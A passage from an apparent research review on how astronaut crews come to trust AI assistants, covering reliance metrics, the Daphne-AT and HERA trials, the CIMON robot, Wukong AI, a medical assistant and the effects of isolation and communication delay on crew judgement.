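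The simplest measure, the share of decisions in which the crew agrees with the assistant, counts following wrong advice as agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to do better. In 20 of them, people first decided on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. This makes it possible to calculate two rates that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023, and which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

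Relative AI reliance = (times the crew was wrong at first and switched to right advice) / (all times the crew was wrong at first and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (times the crew was right at first and stood by its answer against wrong advice) / (all times the crew was right at first and the advice was wrong)

A crew that always followed the assistant would score 100 percent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a crew that never followed it would score the reverse. Both rates exclude cases where the crew's first decision matched the advice, because those cases do not clearly show whether anyone relied on the system, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out.

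Suppose two crews must each decide 20 times whether to replace a part. The assistant is right on 14 of these decisions, and each crew's initial answers are also right on 14.

| What happened | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, right advice, right in the end | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong at first, right advice, switched and was right | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong at first, right advice, did not switch and was wrong | 2 | 0 |
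| Right at first, wrong advice, did not switch and was right | 1 | 3 |
| Right at first, wrong advice, switched and was wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong at first, wrong advice, wrong in the end | 1 | 1 |
| **Final decision agreed with the assistant** | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| **Right in the end** | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

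Both crews agree with the assistant 85 percent of the time, but Crew A makes 13 right decisions and Crew B makes 17. Crew A rejects two good corrections and gives up four right answers, which leaves it with one fewer right decision than if it had always ignored the assistant or always copied it.

Splitting the results this way can change what an experiment appears to show. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in about 38 percent of cases with explanations and 40 percent without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot mistakes.

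Yes-or-no counts do not suit estimates, such as how many hours of air remain. For these, researchers use weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. A crew that guesses 4 hours, hears 10 from the assistant and settles on 8 has moved 4 of the 6 hours between its guess and the assistant's, a weight of 0.67. Judging whether that shift improved the estimate requires knowing how much air actually remained.

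All of these measures need someone to establish the right answer afterwards, which is often difficult with real faults. The two Schemmer rates also need the crew to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and nobody should delay an emergency response to record one. Deciding first may make people think harder about the advice, so a crew could be better calibrated while being measured than on an ordinary day. The rates also give every decision equal weight, although wrongly shutting down an air cleaner matters much more than a scheduling mistake.

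### Signals from the body

Researchers have tried to estimate trust without asking people about it. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data and was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time. Participants wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The software also logged "embedded measures", which are records of ordinary work such as how often and for how long people reviewed the satellite data. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants rated their trust in the system on a slider. Each person completed four sessions, and the study collected 2,304 ratings in total.

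The team fitted a model to five of every six trials and tested it on the sixth. The model explained about 64 percent of the variation in the test ratings, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the test runs, the error ranged from 0.07 for the most predictable participant to 0.21 for someone whose trust swung widely.

However, the model had been trained on other trials from the same people, and its predictions got worse when the team held out all of one person's data. A crew would therefore have to supply hours of ratings before departure. The model would then have to keep working for months, whereas each participant finished this experiment within about a month. Rindfuss and colleagues also say it is unrealistic to expect people to wear all six sensors at work.

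Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, used only an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to estimate trust. Ten students wore caps with 62 electrodes for about an hour while a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station placed blocks on a rack with either 90 or 30 percent accuracy. The students could move a trust slider whenever they liked, and each did so between 66 and 281 times. The researchers built a separate model for each student and compared predictions based on the strength of the signal over each brain region with predictions based on the synchrony between regions. Synchrony predicted the ratings better for most students, but it reduced the error by at most 5 percent for one student and by more than 55 percent for another. The researchers tested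 each model on random moments from the same hour as the data used to fit it, which probably makes prediction look easier than it would be on another day.

The models in both experiments learned to reproduce slider ratings of trust, so errors in the ratings carry over into the models' estimates. If a commander reports more trust in the assistant than he has, a model fitted to his reports will overstate his trust too. Even an accurate estimate would not show whether the assistant deserved that trust.

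AMAIA, the French assistant for Moon and Mars bases, already reads heart rate from the crew's smartwatches, but Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart rate variability or skin conductance as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. Both respond to stress, which a crew in a failing habitat would feel for reasons unrelated to trust. Kohn and colleagues think better of eye tracking as a supplement to behavioural records. It could show, for example, whether a crew member who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at the gas meter.

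### The statistics of four people

Playbook's average trust score, based on 31 people, has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.2 points. With four people and the same spread of answers, the margin would be about 1.0, so the true average could be from 4.9 to the top of the scale. The same caution applies to trust scores from the small crews that have used Daphne-AT.

Even a unanimous change in trust may not be statistically significant. Suppose all four members' trust falls after the assistant makes a serious mistake. If each rating were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would fall one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, which is above the conventional 5 percent threshold.

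That calculation treats the four crew members as independent, but they eat together and discuss the same failures. A standard formula for the effective number of people is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between their answers. For four people and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.6.

Asking more often does not make up for having so few people. Weekly questionnaires over 378 days would produce 216 answers from a crew of four. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.6, those 216 answers would contain about as much information on astronauts in general as 6.6 answers from different astronauts, even if the crew members did not influence each other's answers. Adding more weeks could not raise that number above 6.7.

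Weekly questionnaires would also tire the crew. Each person would rate 648 statements on the full Jian scale, and someone tired of answering may repeat last week's ratings, which would look the same as stable trust. Scharowski and colleagues could drop 15 unsuitable participants out of 1,500, but dropping one member of a four-person crew removes a quarter of the data.

McGrath and colleagues tested a short version with three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust, which would cut the total to 162 ratings. Planners should not switch between versions during a mission. When separate groups read about a poorly performing assistant, the average was 3.45 on the long version and 2.66 on the short one, so a crew that switched could appear to lose about 0.8 points of trust even if its trust had not changed. The short version also has no distrust statements. It may be best to use the short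 version for regular readings and the full scale on a few fixed dates, and to analyze the two sets of scores separately.

Predicting whether a crew will follow advice requires knowing how it makes decisions as well as how much each member trusts the AI. Suppose three members would each accept a certain kind of advice 90 percent of the time and the fourth 20 percent, and each decides independently. If all four must agree, the crew will follow the advice 15 percent of the time. If three votes are enough, it will follow it 78 percent of the time. If the commander is one of the three more trusting members and decides alone, it will follow it 90 percent of the time. The average of the four individual rates is 72.5 percent, which matches none of these results.

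Where time allows, each member could therefore write down an answer privately, before seeing the advice or talking to the others, and somebody could then log the joint decision and who made it. Planners can calculate both Schemmer rates for each person and for the crew. If three of the four had the right answer and the crew still followed wrong advice, something went wrong in how they decided together, and teaching each of them more about the assistant's accuracy may not fix it. (Privacy has limits here, since in a crew of four it is easy to guess who wrote what.)

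### Repeated measurements and planted cases

Mission planners usually need to know about these four crew members rather than astronauts in general, so repeated measurements of the same four are useful. One person's trust rating of 6 may mean the same as another's 4, but a drop from 6 to 4 in the same person is worth asking about. About ten readings before departure would show how much each person's answers normally vary.

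Planners can also run an experiment on a single crew by randomising the timing. Suppose they want to know whether a weekly list of the assistant's past errors makes the crew check its advice more often. They pick the starting week at random from 20 candidates. If checking rises more at the chosen week than at any of the other 19, the result is significant at the 5 percent level, because if the list had no effect, the chosen week would show the largest rise only one time in 20. The crew's small size does not matter, since the randomness is in the choice of week.

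A crew's response to wrong advice is harder to measure because a good assistant seldom gives any. In the table above, only five decisions per crew tested whether it would keep a right answer when the assistant advised a wrong one. With a uniform prior, the 90 percent credible interval for the true rate of doing so is 6 to 58 percent for Crew A and 27 to 85 percent for Crew B. These intervals overlap too much for the 20 decisions to show which crew is better at resisting wrong advice.

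Planted test cases, exercises with a known answer in which the assistant deliberately gives wrong advice, can supply the missing evidence. Suppose a crew passes if it rejects the advice in at least eight of ten such cases. A crew that would reject 90 percent of wrong advice has a 93 percent chance of passing, one that would reject 70 percent has a 38 percent chance, and one that would reject only 40 percent, about the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, has a 1 percent chance. Ten cases will therefore expose severe overtrust but often miss milder overtrust. The exercises also need cases with surprising but correct advice, because otherwise a crew could pass by rejecting everything.

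The crew should agree to such exercises before departure, and the exercises should run on simulated equipment so that nobody shuts down a real air cleaner. People who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual, which would inflate the results. Frequent planted errors could also convince the crew that the assistant is worse than it is, unless they are told afterwards which errors were planted. One case a fortnight would give 27 in a 378-day mission, enough for ten with wrong advice and 17 with right advice. Detecting a change during the mission would take more cases. If the crew caught all five wrong answers in the first half and three of five in the second, the drop could easily be chance, but it would be a good reason to hold the next exercise early.

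## What studies of simulated and real missions have found

Very few researchers have given an AI assistant to an isolated crew and measured the effects. The fullest attempt involves Daphne-AT, a fault-diagnosis assistant from Texas A&M University. Daniel Selva's team there tested it with students in a laboratory and then with crews who spent 45 days in a NASA habitat. It clearly helped the students, but it had no significant effect on how quickly the crews resolved faults. The remaining evidence comes from studies of scheduling software, a survey, interviews, and short trials on the ground and in orbit.

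### How Daphne-AT works

Daphne-AT monitors a habitat's life-support readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide concentrations. When a reading leaves its normal range, the assistant alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and shows a procedure for fixing the problem, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links each component to its possible faults and each fault to the procedures for resolving it. Selva, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that the graph has several hundred nodes and links. They took most of these from procedures used in HERA (the Human Exploration Research Analog), a Johnson Space Center habitat where crews of four live through simulated missions.

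An assistant built this way is less likely than a language model to invent a procedure, but it can give little help with a fault that is not in the graph. The version the crews used also could not take in their own observations. Dutta, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, give the example of a reading that could mean either a clogged filter or a failing sensor. A crew member who opened the unit and found a clean filter had no way to tell Daphne-AT, so the crew had to combine that finding with the assistant's diagnosis themselves. The team planned a later version that would ask the crew to inspect the filter and revise its diagnosis based on what they found.

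The team had also wanted people to talk to the assistant, but dropped speech for the HERA missions. Speech recognition that had worked in the laboratory became much worse in the habitat, probably because of echo. Early tests there also showed that people handling hardware needed to use the assistant hands-free, and that it needed a wake word. A crew that has to repeat itself to the assistant may well think less of its advice, even though these problems don't affect the quality of its diagnoses.

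### The laboratory trial

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 people who had technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25. In each of two sessions, one with the assistant and one without, each participant had to resolve five life-support faults in a virtual model of HERA. One fault was a breakdown of the unit that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

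Participants resolved an average of 4.1 of the five faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it (p = 0.002). They also worked faster with it, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Their self-rated workload on a standard NASA questionnaire fell from about 66 to 46.

The result for situational awareness, or how well people follow what is going on, is less clear. The average rose from 4.41 to 5.19, with p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Josan and colleagues call this marginally higher, while the university's account says awareness did not change significantly, and both descriptions are fair. The result matters because an assistant can reduce workload by doing people's thinking for them, which would leave them less able to notice its mistakes. The study shows no sign of this, but participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel that they understand a fault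 when they have only followed instructions.

More than 70 percent of participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. The published results don't show whether they were right, because they cover how often the person and the assistant succeeded together without separately reporting how often the assistant's diagnoses were correct. Participants working with the assistant failed on nearly one fault in five. They may have received bad advice in some of those cases, and run out of time or misread good advice in others.

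### The trial in HERA

The HERA crews included NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals. Selva and colleagues report that in the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The four then worked together on six more complex faults, again with the assistant for half of them.

After that first mission, the team reported that all results so far, including those from the laboratory, showed significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness. According to the later account from Texas A&M Engineering, however, using Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long the HERA participants took to resolve the faults. That account does not cover how completely they resolved them, which the team also measured. A planner who had chosen an assistant based on the first crew's results would have been too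 optimistic.

Accounts of the trial's size also differ. The university mentions eight crews of four, which would be 32 people. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 people on four missions, as does *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025), which covers another study in the same campaign. Sixteen therefore seems right for this campaign. The university may have included a later campaign or made a mistake.

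Selva attributes the smaller advantage partly to training and experience. He says the professionals had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different faults, and that the team had a limited number of faults to present. Practice should make Daphne-AT more useful as people get used to it, but less necessary as they get used to the faults. If practice explains the result, the second effect must have been stronger.

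Experience could also have produced a ceiling effect, in which people already do so well that an assistant can't help them much. The students failed on almost half the faults when they worked without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. The HERA crews probably had much less, especially since the knowledge graph consisted largely of HERA's own procedures. An assistant that mostly repeats what a crew has just learned can't speed them up much. It might still help with a procedure they last practised a year ago, but a 45-day mission is too short to test this.

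The small number of people may not fully explain the HERA result. If the laboratory team used an ordinary paired test, a p-value of 0.002 with 12 people implies an average gain about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. A trial with 16 people would detect an effect of that size about 99 percent of the time, and an effect half that size about 58 percent of the time. This comparison is rough, because the laboratory study measured faults resolved and the HERA result is for time. But it suggests that the benefit really was smaller in HERA, though it may not have been zero.

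The two trials differed in both training and habitat, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. Testing students in the laboratory after giving them the same preparation as a HERA crew would help to do so. This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), a podcast interview with Selva, lists task complexity and trust among the other influences on how much the assistant helped, and compares AI with the emergency charts that crews can use. That comparison matters when deciding what to send, because for a familiar fault, a good chart may do most of what the assistant does and is easier to check.

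### What the trust scores can support

Josan measured trust in both trials with the Jian questionnaire, the 12-statement scale described earlier. The abstract doesn't give the scoring range, so the same score could indicate very different levels of trust. The last two columns below show each score as an average answer from 1 to 7 under two plausible scoring methods.

| Setting | Trust score (standard error) | If it is the sum of all 12 statements | If it is the sum of the six favourable statements |
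|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, alone (12 people) | 30.67 (2.83) | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| HERA, alone (16 people) | 25.95 (3.03) | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| HERA, in groups of four (the same 16) | 30.60 (3.14) | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The last column fits better with the 70 percent of laboratory participants who found Daphne-AT trustworthy, but choosing it on that basis would be a guess, and the team may have used another method. These scores therefore can't be called high or low, or compared with the 5.94 that people gave the scheduling software Playbook.

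The differences between the scores are also uncertain. The gap between students and HERA participants working alone is 4.7 points, about 1.1 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (2024), a companion abstract by Josan, describes the students as novices and the HERA participants as experts, but the gap is weak evidence that experts trust an assistant less. Neither abstract reports a significance test.

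The gap between the scores for working alone and working in a group is almost the same size. Because the same people gave both sets of answers, it could be statistically significant, but only if the correlation between their two scores were above roughly 0.75. This calculation also treats the 16 people as independent, although they answered after working in only four crews.

Even a significant result would be hard to interpret. People in the group sessions had company, but they also faced harder faults and had already used the assistant alone, and any of these could raise trust. To isolate the effect of the group, the team would have needed to give some crews the group sessions first and match the difficulty of the faults between the solo and group sessions.

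### Scheduling in HERA and on the ground

Karasinski and colleagues tested extra scheduling aids on the same campaign, so presumably with the same 16 people. Each person used Playbook to plan one working day for the whole crew, and half of them had the extra aids. Those with the aids finished 20 percent faster and committed 33 percent fewer violations, such as putting an activity where its constraints do not allow it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

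Karasinski and colleagues attribute the result to the study's operational limitations, which is plausible. With eight people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. A 20 percent saving would be that large only if the standard deviation of people's times were no more than about 13 percent of the average, and planning times probably vary more than that. But aids with no effect could also have produced these numbers. The results justify another trial, and perhaps carrying the aids, since they do little harm if they fail, but they don't justify cutting the time a crew sets aside for planning.

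In the NASA Ames experiment that supplied the Playbook trust score, Marquez and colleagues instead studied where trust in such a tool comes from. The 31 participants, most of whom had little planning experience, worked remotely and completed nine trials each, either building a schedule from 24 activities or rearranging one. Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 5.95 and 5.93.

Trust correlated with how efficient (r = 0.64), dependable (0.67) and novel (0.51) people found the software. But people rated trust and usability in the same sitting, so someone who simply liked the software might have rated it highly on both. Trust did not correlate significantly with people's general tendency to trust machines, their workload or their scheduling experience. With 31 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest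 influence of personality or experience.

Marquez and colleagues suggest that highly usable features could help calibrate trust. Their experiment does not show this, because Playbook was reliable throughout, so they could not observe whether trust would fall when it should. They also argue that a crew's trust in specialised space software depends only on experience, since such tools have no brand or reputation. That may have been true of Playbook, but a crew that takes a language model to Mars will probably have used something similar at home for years and will already have an opinion of it.

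### What astronauts say they want

For her dissertation, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. Twenty-seven started it and 25 finished. Most were analog astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

None of the 27 respondents preferred an AI that makes decisions fully autonomously. Sixteen liked a collaborative approach and 14 liked human decisions with AI as a tool, so some evidently chose both. Anderson puts the margin of error at 17.6 percentage points, but that figure assumes an evenly split opinion and is less useful for a result of zero. If 11 of the 123 people favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 27 would include none of them about 6 percent of the time. This sample was also not random, since people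 with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

The survey then presented four situations: running life support, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while a backup runs, and responding to a hole in the hull. Respondents most often preferred the AI to be an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though answers varied with the situation. They wanted greater reliability in more dangerous situations. In one situation, 92 percent wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99 percent of the time. By the earlier calculation, a crew would need to see 299 successes in a row to be confident of that, so the evidence would have to come from testing before launch.

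Nearly all respondents wanted a human override to be available at all times, and up to 84 percent wanted fully explainable decisions. They disagreed more in their written comments. One respondent would be more comfortable with a system that outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. Another suggested short explanations during an emergency and a detailed log for later. A third wanted the model frozen before flight so that the versions on board and on the ground stayed identical. A fourth complained that current AI lies confidently, and said that a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight.

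The survey's only information about life at sea is a comment from an engineer who works with shipboard systems that are 20 to 40 years old and have no AI. The engineer accepted that AI could help with routine operations but worried that people would lose the knowledge needed to repair the machinery.

For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025) interviewed three astronauts, who had spent about 900 days in space between them, and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists. Each interview lasted around half an hour. All 15 people had used conversational assistants such as Alexa or ChatGPT, and several had worked with CIMON, the robot on the space station.

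Many were sceptical. One engineer said the voice systems his team had tried were "consistently terrible", and another wanted an assistant to work ten times out of ten. An instructor would keep AI in a supporting role until its answers were reliable, and would not yet use it on a spacewalk. These doubts may be well calibrated to the systems these people had used, but they would become undertrust if a crew applied them unchanged to a much better assistant. The quoted comments on reliability all come from engineers, instructors and a scientist, so they are weak evidence of what astronauts think.

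Most interviewees also preferred a neutral, logical assistant over one that imitates a person, particularly in an emergency. One engineer disliked the idea of software reading his heart rate and then speaking to him calmly, though he thought some people would love a joke every five minutes. A few interviewees did value social and emotional cues. An instructor was sure that crews on spacewalks outside the space station would rather talk to the person in mission control they had trained with. A Mars crew can't have that conversation in real time, and the interviewees generally saw a stronger case for an assistant there, if it worked without a connection to Earth.

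In the survey and the interviews, people described what they expected to want, which may not predict how they would act. For example, someone who insists on an override button may still follow a wrong diagnosis from the AI instead of using the button.

### CIMON on the space station

CIMON (Crew Interactive Mobile Companion) is a free-floating robot about the size of a medicine ball, with a screen for a face. Airbus built it for the German space agency, DLR, and it processes speech with IBM's Watson software. The German astronaut Alexander Gerst tried it on the International Space Station on 15 November 2018. In about 90 minutes, CIMON flew around, found his face, displayed the instructions for a student experiment on crystals, played a song and took pictures. DLR's *World premiere* (2018), published the next day, quotes a project manager who was relieved that the cooperation had gone so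 smoothly.

Two weeks later, the European Space Agency posted a video showing problems that DLR had left out. CIMON got stuck in music mode and kept sinking below eye level. While Gerst tried to work out why, it asked him to be nice, then asked whether he didn't like being there with it, and finally asked him not to be so mean, according to IFLScience. Gerst joked that it was a bit sensitive. Johnson (2018), in *CIMON the European space robot cops an attitude in first test run*, called the robot healthy but moody.

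Nobody was harmed, and one odd exchange is weak evidence of how crews respond to assistants in general, but it does illustrate a design problem. CIMON's complaints did not tell Gerst why it was stuck, and he had to deal with them on top of the fault. A crew trying to fix an air cleaner would have less patience for this. The episode also shows that official announcements can mislead people evaluating assistants, because the statement about smooth cooperation and the awkward video describe the same session.

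CIMON did not learn from its users, and it sent every spoken request by satellite to computers in Frankfurt, with a delay of 0.4 seconds each way. On Mars, the same design could take 44 minutes to answer a question, so its performance near Earth is weak evidence of how it would serve a distant crew.

A second version of CIMON flew in December 2019 (IBM, 2019). Bensch and colleagues describe the improvements as minor, though they included software to detect the emotional tone of speech. CIMON was still in use in 2025, when Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi gave it spoken commands to steer a flying camera in another part of the station. IBM, which had added newer language software, reports that Onishi used the camera's pictures to find hidden objects, including a hammer and a Rubik's Cube. This was a good test of whether two agencies' robots could work together, but it did not require Onishi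 to decide whether to believe anything CIMON told him.

### Language models in orbit and in medical trials

China's Tiangong space station received a language-model assistant called Wukong AI in July 2025. Mukherjee, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that it was the first large AI model used on the station. The model draws on a knowledge base of spaceflight standards. The day before a spacewalk that August, astronauts Chen Dong and Wang Jie asked it for their work schedule, and it quickly returned links and guidance. Wang called the content "highly comprehensive", according to China Daily (2025).

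The favourable comment appeared in state media and concerned only one request, and comprehensive advice can still contain a wrong step. The request was a lookup, the kind of task an assistant with a good library should do best. The crew was in low orbit, so they could presumably have checked the answer against the ground's plan. The trial shows that astronauts will use a language model while preparing for dangerous work, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

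NASA and Google have tested a medical assistant more systematically, though only on Earth. The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant is meant to help a crew diagnose and treat illness without live contact with a doctor. Google reports promising early results for diagnosis in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025). Nelson and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation*. They adapted a medical school exam in which candidates work through staged cases. A volunteer played the crew's medical officer, and physicians compared the assistant's recommendations with those of expert clinicians.

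The assistant was highly accurate on diagnosis but scored lower on treatment, and it sometimes struggled with complex cases. A medical officer who sees it make several good diagnoses could easily trust its choice of drug just as much, although it is weaker there and a mistake could do immediate damage. The exam therefore helps planners decide how much crews should rely on the assistant for each task. However, planners cannot use the results in the checking rule because no percentages were published. The exam also graded the assistant's advice rather than the volunteer's judgement of it.

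Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes a later demonstration at the Johnson Space Center, in which the assistant guided someone through a simulated case of pain in the side, including an ultrasound scan to look for a kidney stone. Ejenta, a company that worked on the system, calls it a prototype that NASA does not use for operational decisions. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology*, says the ultrasound work confirms that the assistant can provide immediate medical support, but one successful demonstration seems too little to confirm this. The developers had also prepared for kidney stones, and a real patient's pain might have a cause they had not planned for.

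The assistant originally depended on cloud computers. Red Hat, which backs the software that now runs it, says researchers have moved it to a disconnected machine on the ground, a twin of a computer on the space station. This removes the dependence on Earth that limited CIMON. If the offline version uses a smaller model, researchers will need to repeat any results from the cloud version.

### Wrong advice, newer models and the chance to leave

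None of these studies reports how often people followed or rejected wrong advice. The HERA trial could have measured this, but probably only with planted cases of the kind described earlier. If all four missions kept the first one's design, people used Daphne-AT on 60 faults, 48 individually and 12 in groups. An assistant that was wrong one time in ten would have given about six wrong diagnoses, far too few to estimate how often crews catch them.

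Most of the systems are also much older or weaker than the models a crew might take today. Daphne-AT looked up answers in a graph, and CIMON followed fixed scripts. Even the medical assistant used models such as Llama 3 in its early tests, according to The Jerusalem Post. A current model could reason about a fault that no procedure covers, so it might help experienced crews where Daphne-AT did not. It could also give them a persuasive wrong answer, which a graph with no entry for the fault would be unlikely to do. The HERA result is therefore a poor guide to the benefits and dangers of a newer assistant.

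Volunteers in the 45-day HERA simulation in Houston could withdraw and go home, and they knew that the air system failure was simulated, so it was fairly safe to ignore the assistant or to follow it out of curiosity. Real danger might make people check its answers more carefully, or it might make them more willing to accept any confident answer. Researchers cannot tell which from a simulation without that danger.

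## What isolation does to a crew's judgement

Isolation can change a crew over a year even if its assistant stays the same. An isolated crew waits longer for outside advice, may sleep badly and get bored, and hears the same few opinions every day. Any of these could make the crew more or less ready to believe the assistant, and it is hard to predict which. A crew that feels less connected to ground control may lean on the assistant because it answers at once, or resist it as a tool of ground control, which chose it and may read its logs.

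Researchers have studied isolated people since the 1950s, but mostly in their dealings with mission control, crewmates and recorded voices. The trial of Daphne-AT in HERA comes closest to a direct test of how isolation affects trust in an assistant. Bell, Dev and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Factors and Behavioral Performance Exploration Measures in Human Exploration Research Analog* that the communication delay increased during that campaign's missions. However, the published trust scores compare working alone with working in a group and don't separate short delays from long ones. We can therefore only infer what the other findings imply for trust in an assistant.

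### Waiting for answers

In an experiment on communication delays, three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 people on the ground carried out ten ordinary tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way on voice, text and video (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*). Mission managers had suggested 50 seconds as long enough to study without endangering the station. According to *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), the crew reported lower well-being, poorer communication, stress and frustration on the delayed tasks.

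The weekly cleaning was the only task the crew did in the same form with and without the delay, so differences between tasks may explain part of this result. One astronaut doubted having taken part enough to provide useful data. The three also wanted future studies to include emergencies and work that needs frequent exchanges with the ground, where a delay should do the most harm.

On NASA's undersea mission NEEMO 16, a crew in the Aquarius habitat handled three urgent and unfamiliar tasks, with communication delays of zero, five and ten minutes each way. Palinkas, Chou and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance* that five minutes felt the same as having no contact. "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own," one participant said. In a simulated lionfish sting, waiting to hear from the flight surgeon put the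 patient's safety at risk. Ground staff also responded to what they had last seen the crew doing, and so missed whatever had happened since.

A crew could be right to rely more on an assistant that reads the current sensor data than on an expert who is ten minutes behind. But advice is not more likely to be correct because it arrives sooner. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, summarised by Karasinski and colleagues, teams took longer to repair system failures when their communication was delayed, but teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs. If waiting gives people time to think, an assistant that answers at once would take that time away.

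A crew could also learn from delays to ignore advice. HERA crew members told Karasinski and colleagues that they disregarded messages from mission control that were outdated or irrelevant to the current task. That was often sensible, but crews might extend the habit to an assistant that relays the ground's instructions or works from old drawings. In another HERA study in the same review, only one message in five reached its intended recipient with a three-minute delay, compared with four in five without a delay. A crew that relies on the ground for a second opinion may therefore never receive it.

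Karasinski and colleagues coded 52 studies, 15 of which were relevant to spaceflight and examined the effects of delay. None of the outcomes they list for those 15 concerns trust in an assistant. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, an earlier account of the same kind of search, also reports a shortage of research on how people solve problems at the longest delays expected on a Mars mission.

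### Drifting away from the ground

The longest simulated flight to Mars, Mars-500, kept six men in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. For *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) asked each man every week whether he had had a conflict. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with each other. These figures count weekly reports, so a long dispute could appear several times. Two of the men made 85 percent of the reports, so the figures don't show that the whole crew turned against mission control.

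Reports of conflict with mission control fell from 23 in the first half of the mission to 12 in the second, apart from a peak around the simulated landing. The drop may partly reflect less contact rather than a better relationship, since the crew was also telling the ground less. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova et al., 2021) describes how the Mars-500 crew gradually reported fewer needs and problems and made more decisions alone. Sometimes mission control could not make good decisions because it did not know the situation on board. Both sides became less satisfied with their contacts and acted on assumptions about each other. The researchers call this "detachment".

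Supolkina and colleagues looked for the same pattern in SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated Moon mission in the same facility with three women and three men. The crew could telephone mission control without a delay during the first and last ten days. In between, messages took five minutes each way. The crew made 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days, and 34 calls totalling 77 minutes in the last ten. The delay cannot directly explain this drop, because neither period had one. Over the mission, the crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week near the end, and the crew mentioned problems and made requests less often. Contact rose again for a while during the simulated landing, so the crew still talked to the ground when something important was happening.

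Much of this may be harmless, because people who have learned to run a habitat need less help. Supolkina and colleagues accept that growing skill accounts for part of the decline. Independence may even be good for a crew. In a 105-day pilot study for Mars-500, crew members rated their mood and self-direction higher when they had more freedom to plan their work. Palinkas and colleagues report better cohesion and performance during the more independent phase of NEEMO 14, another undersea mission, but that phase came second, so practice may have contributed.

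Even an otherwise harmless decline in reporting could hurt calibration. If a crew stops mentioning small problems, it will probably also stop mentioning the assistant's small mistakes. Ground staff would then keep judging the assistant by its pre-departure test results, and could not warn the crew about a pattern in those mistakes that only outsiders had time to notice.

Crew members might ask the assistant some of the questions they no longer ask the ground. But if they stopped asking because they had learned the answers, they would need the assistant less too. They seem more likely to resist the assistant if it also enforces the schedule or reports on them. Controllers in the studies that Karasinski and colleagues reviewed said that delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew, and they might be tempted to have software do it for them.

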